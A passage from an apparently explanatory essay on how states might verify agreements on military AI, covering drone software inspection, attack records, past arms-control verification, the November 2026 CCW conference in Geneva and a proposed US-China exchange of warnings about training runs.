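Reading weapon code could help a rival find a flaw that disables a whole fleet. Under Mittelsteadt's scheme, inspectors would read only the checkpoint and the release mechanism, and on later visits they could compare hashes instead of rereading all the code. States could reduce the risk further by building the checkpoint to a published design, so that inspectors would learn nothing new from it. Inspectors could also pick drones by serial number for the state to bring to a neutral site, which would keep foreigners off the air base. Earlier treaties used similar restrictions. The Korean armistice, for example, let inspection teams count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

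States would probably find inspection of attack records the easiest to accept. Inspectors would hold only the records' hashes and times until they asked for a particular record, which by then would have lost much of its military value. It could still reveal the army's tactics or a war crime. Coe and Vaynman's model covers only information that helps a rival in a conflict, so it omits embarrassment and the fear of prosecution, which might be the main reasons to refuse.

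Inspectors could check a rule that a person must order each attack with access only to the code around the release mechanism and to attack records. To check a rule about what the model can recognise, they would need the data or at least a sealed test of the weights. To enforce a ban on secretly training small models, they would need access to ordinary computers all over the country, and it is hard to imagine any major military power agreeing to that.

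### How often states have agreed to inspections

Wan and colleagues analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Oversight in the rest ranged from consultation between the parties, through self-reporting, to independent verification. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

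The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so its categories deserve some caution. A treaty can also work without formal oversight. The limits on battleships between the world wars held down spending on large warships for more than a decade. That precedent offers little reassurance about learned models, because outsiders can't observe their development the way they could watch a shipyard.

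New START was one of only two agreements from the 2010s with independent verification. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, as they did for years, so they seem unlikely to agree to inspections of drone software.

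Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman would dispute the need for trust, since good inspections are meant to replace it. The nuclear record partly supports them. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, which operated between states that deeply distrusted each other. But those systems all grew out of weaker ones, and military AI has no weaker system to build on. Nuclear inspectors checked only research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and only intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

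### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the resulting text a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

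The convention's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what to do next. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven other countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in 2027. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

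The CCW decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block agreement. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

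*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's wording changed on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft contained neither, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold's newsletter favours a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

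The expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The disputes that Løvold and Jurist describe were about whether to have binding rules, not how to check compliance with them. In Løvold's account, the closest reference to checking is a phrase in Friday's draft about measures to strengthen the implementation of the laws of war, which might have covered legal reviews, testing or records. The agreed phrase does not rule these out, so the experts could still propose them, but Russia or the United States could block the proposal.

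The outcome is therefore weak evidence of which inspections states would accept. It does show that two of the main military powers already oppose a binding rule, although no one has yet asked them to open a drone for inspection, and better privacy protection would not overcome that objection.

### A treaty made elsewhere

States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues describe how, in 2007, governments frustrated by vetoes began a separate process. These governments agreed on the goal before talks started, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included civil society groups. The resulting convention was signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues still credit the convention with making the use of these weapons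 more damaging to a state's reputation.

An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably have the same gap, but its members could use it to test inspections. Most would have few such weapons and therefore few secrets to lose. Several of them could keep attack records during exercises, deposit the hashes and let inspectors from another member audit a sample. They would learn how often equipment faults look like violations and what the records reveal. This would be the kind of limited first system that Baker recommends, and the larger powers could join later without having to trust an untested method.

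The cluster munitions convention has no formal inspection regime, so it is not a precedent for states accepting inspection. Campaigners might also see inspections as a distraction, since each added obligation gives a hesitant government another reason not to sign.

### A warning exchange between the United States and China

Daley examines a much narrower agreement, in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a set amount of compute. Neither would have to limit its models. A jointly run office would compare reports from data centres with lists of chips, and could request a visit if it found a discrepancy. The proposal is a thought experiment, and neither government has adopted it.

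A warning exchange reduces the temptation to cheat, because a secret run would give a state only surprise. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of success, inspectors had to catch 62.5 per cent of attempts. If the prize fell from 40 to 20, they would have to catch only 12.5 per cent. But a state would also gain less from an agreement that lets the race continue, so a modest agreement is not always much easier to verify. If its value fell from 10 to 5 as well, the minimum would rise to 50 per cent.

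The warning would also have to arrive in time. A very large data centre could train a frontier model in about three weeks, so a monthly report might come after the developer had trained and copied it. Weekly or continuous reports would solve this, but they would reveal more about when and how often a laboratory runs experiments.

This exchange would require both governments to believe that a small lead will not last. A leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has no reason to warn anyone. Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to stay ahead, would presumably reject even this exchange. It would also do nothing about small models such as target recognisers.

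Even governments willing to accept inspections would have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

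Daley suggests that technical experts begin joint tests before governments take fixed positions. They could plant undeclared training runs in a test data centre, measure how many the monitors find and how quickly, and record what else the monitors learn. An international group of scientists spent two decades on comparable work for the later nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.
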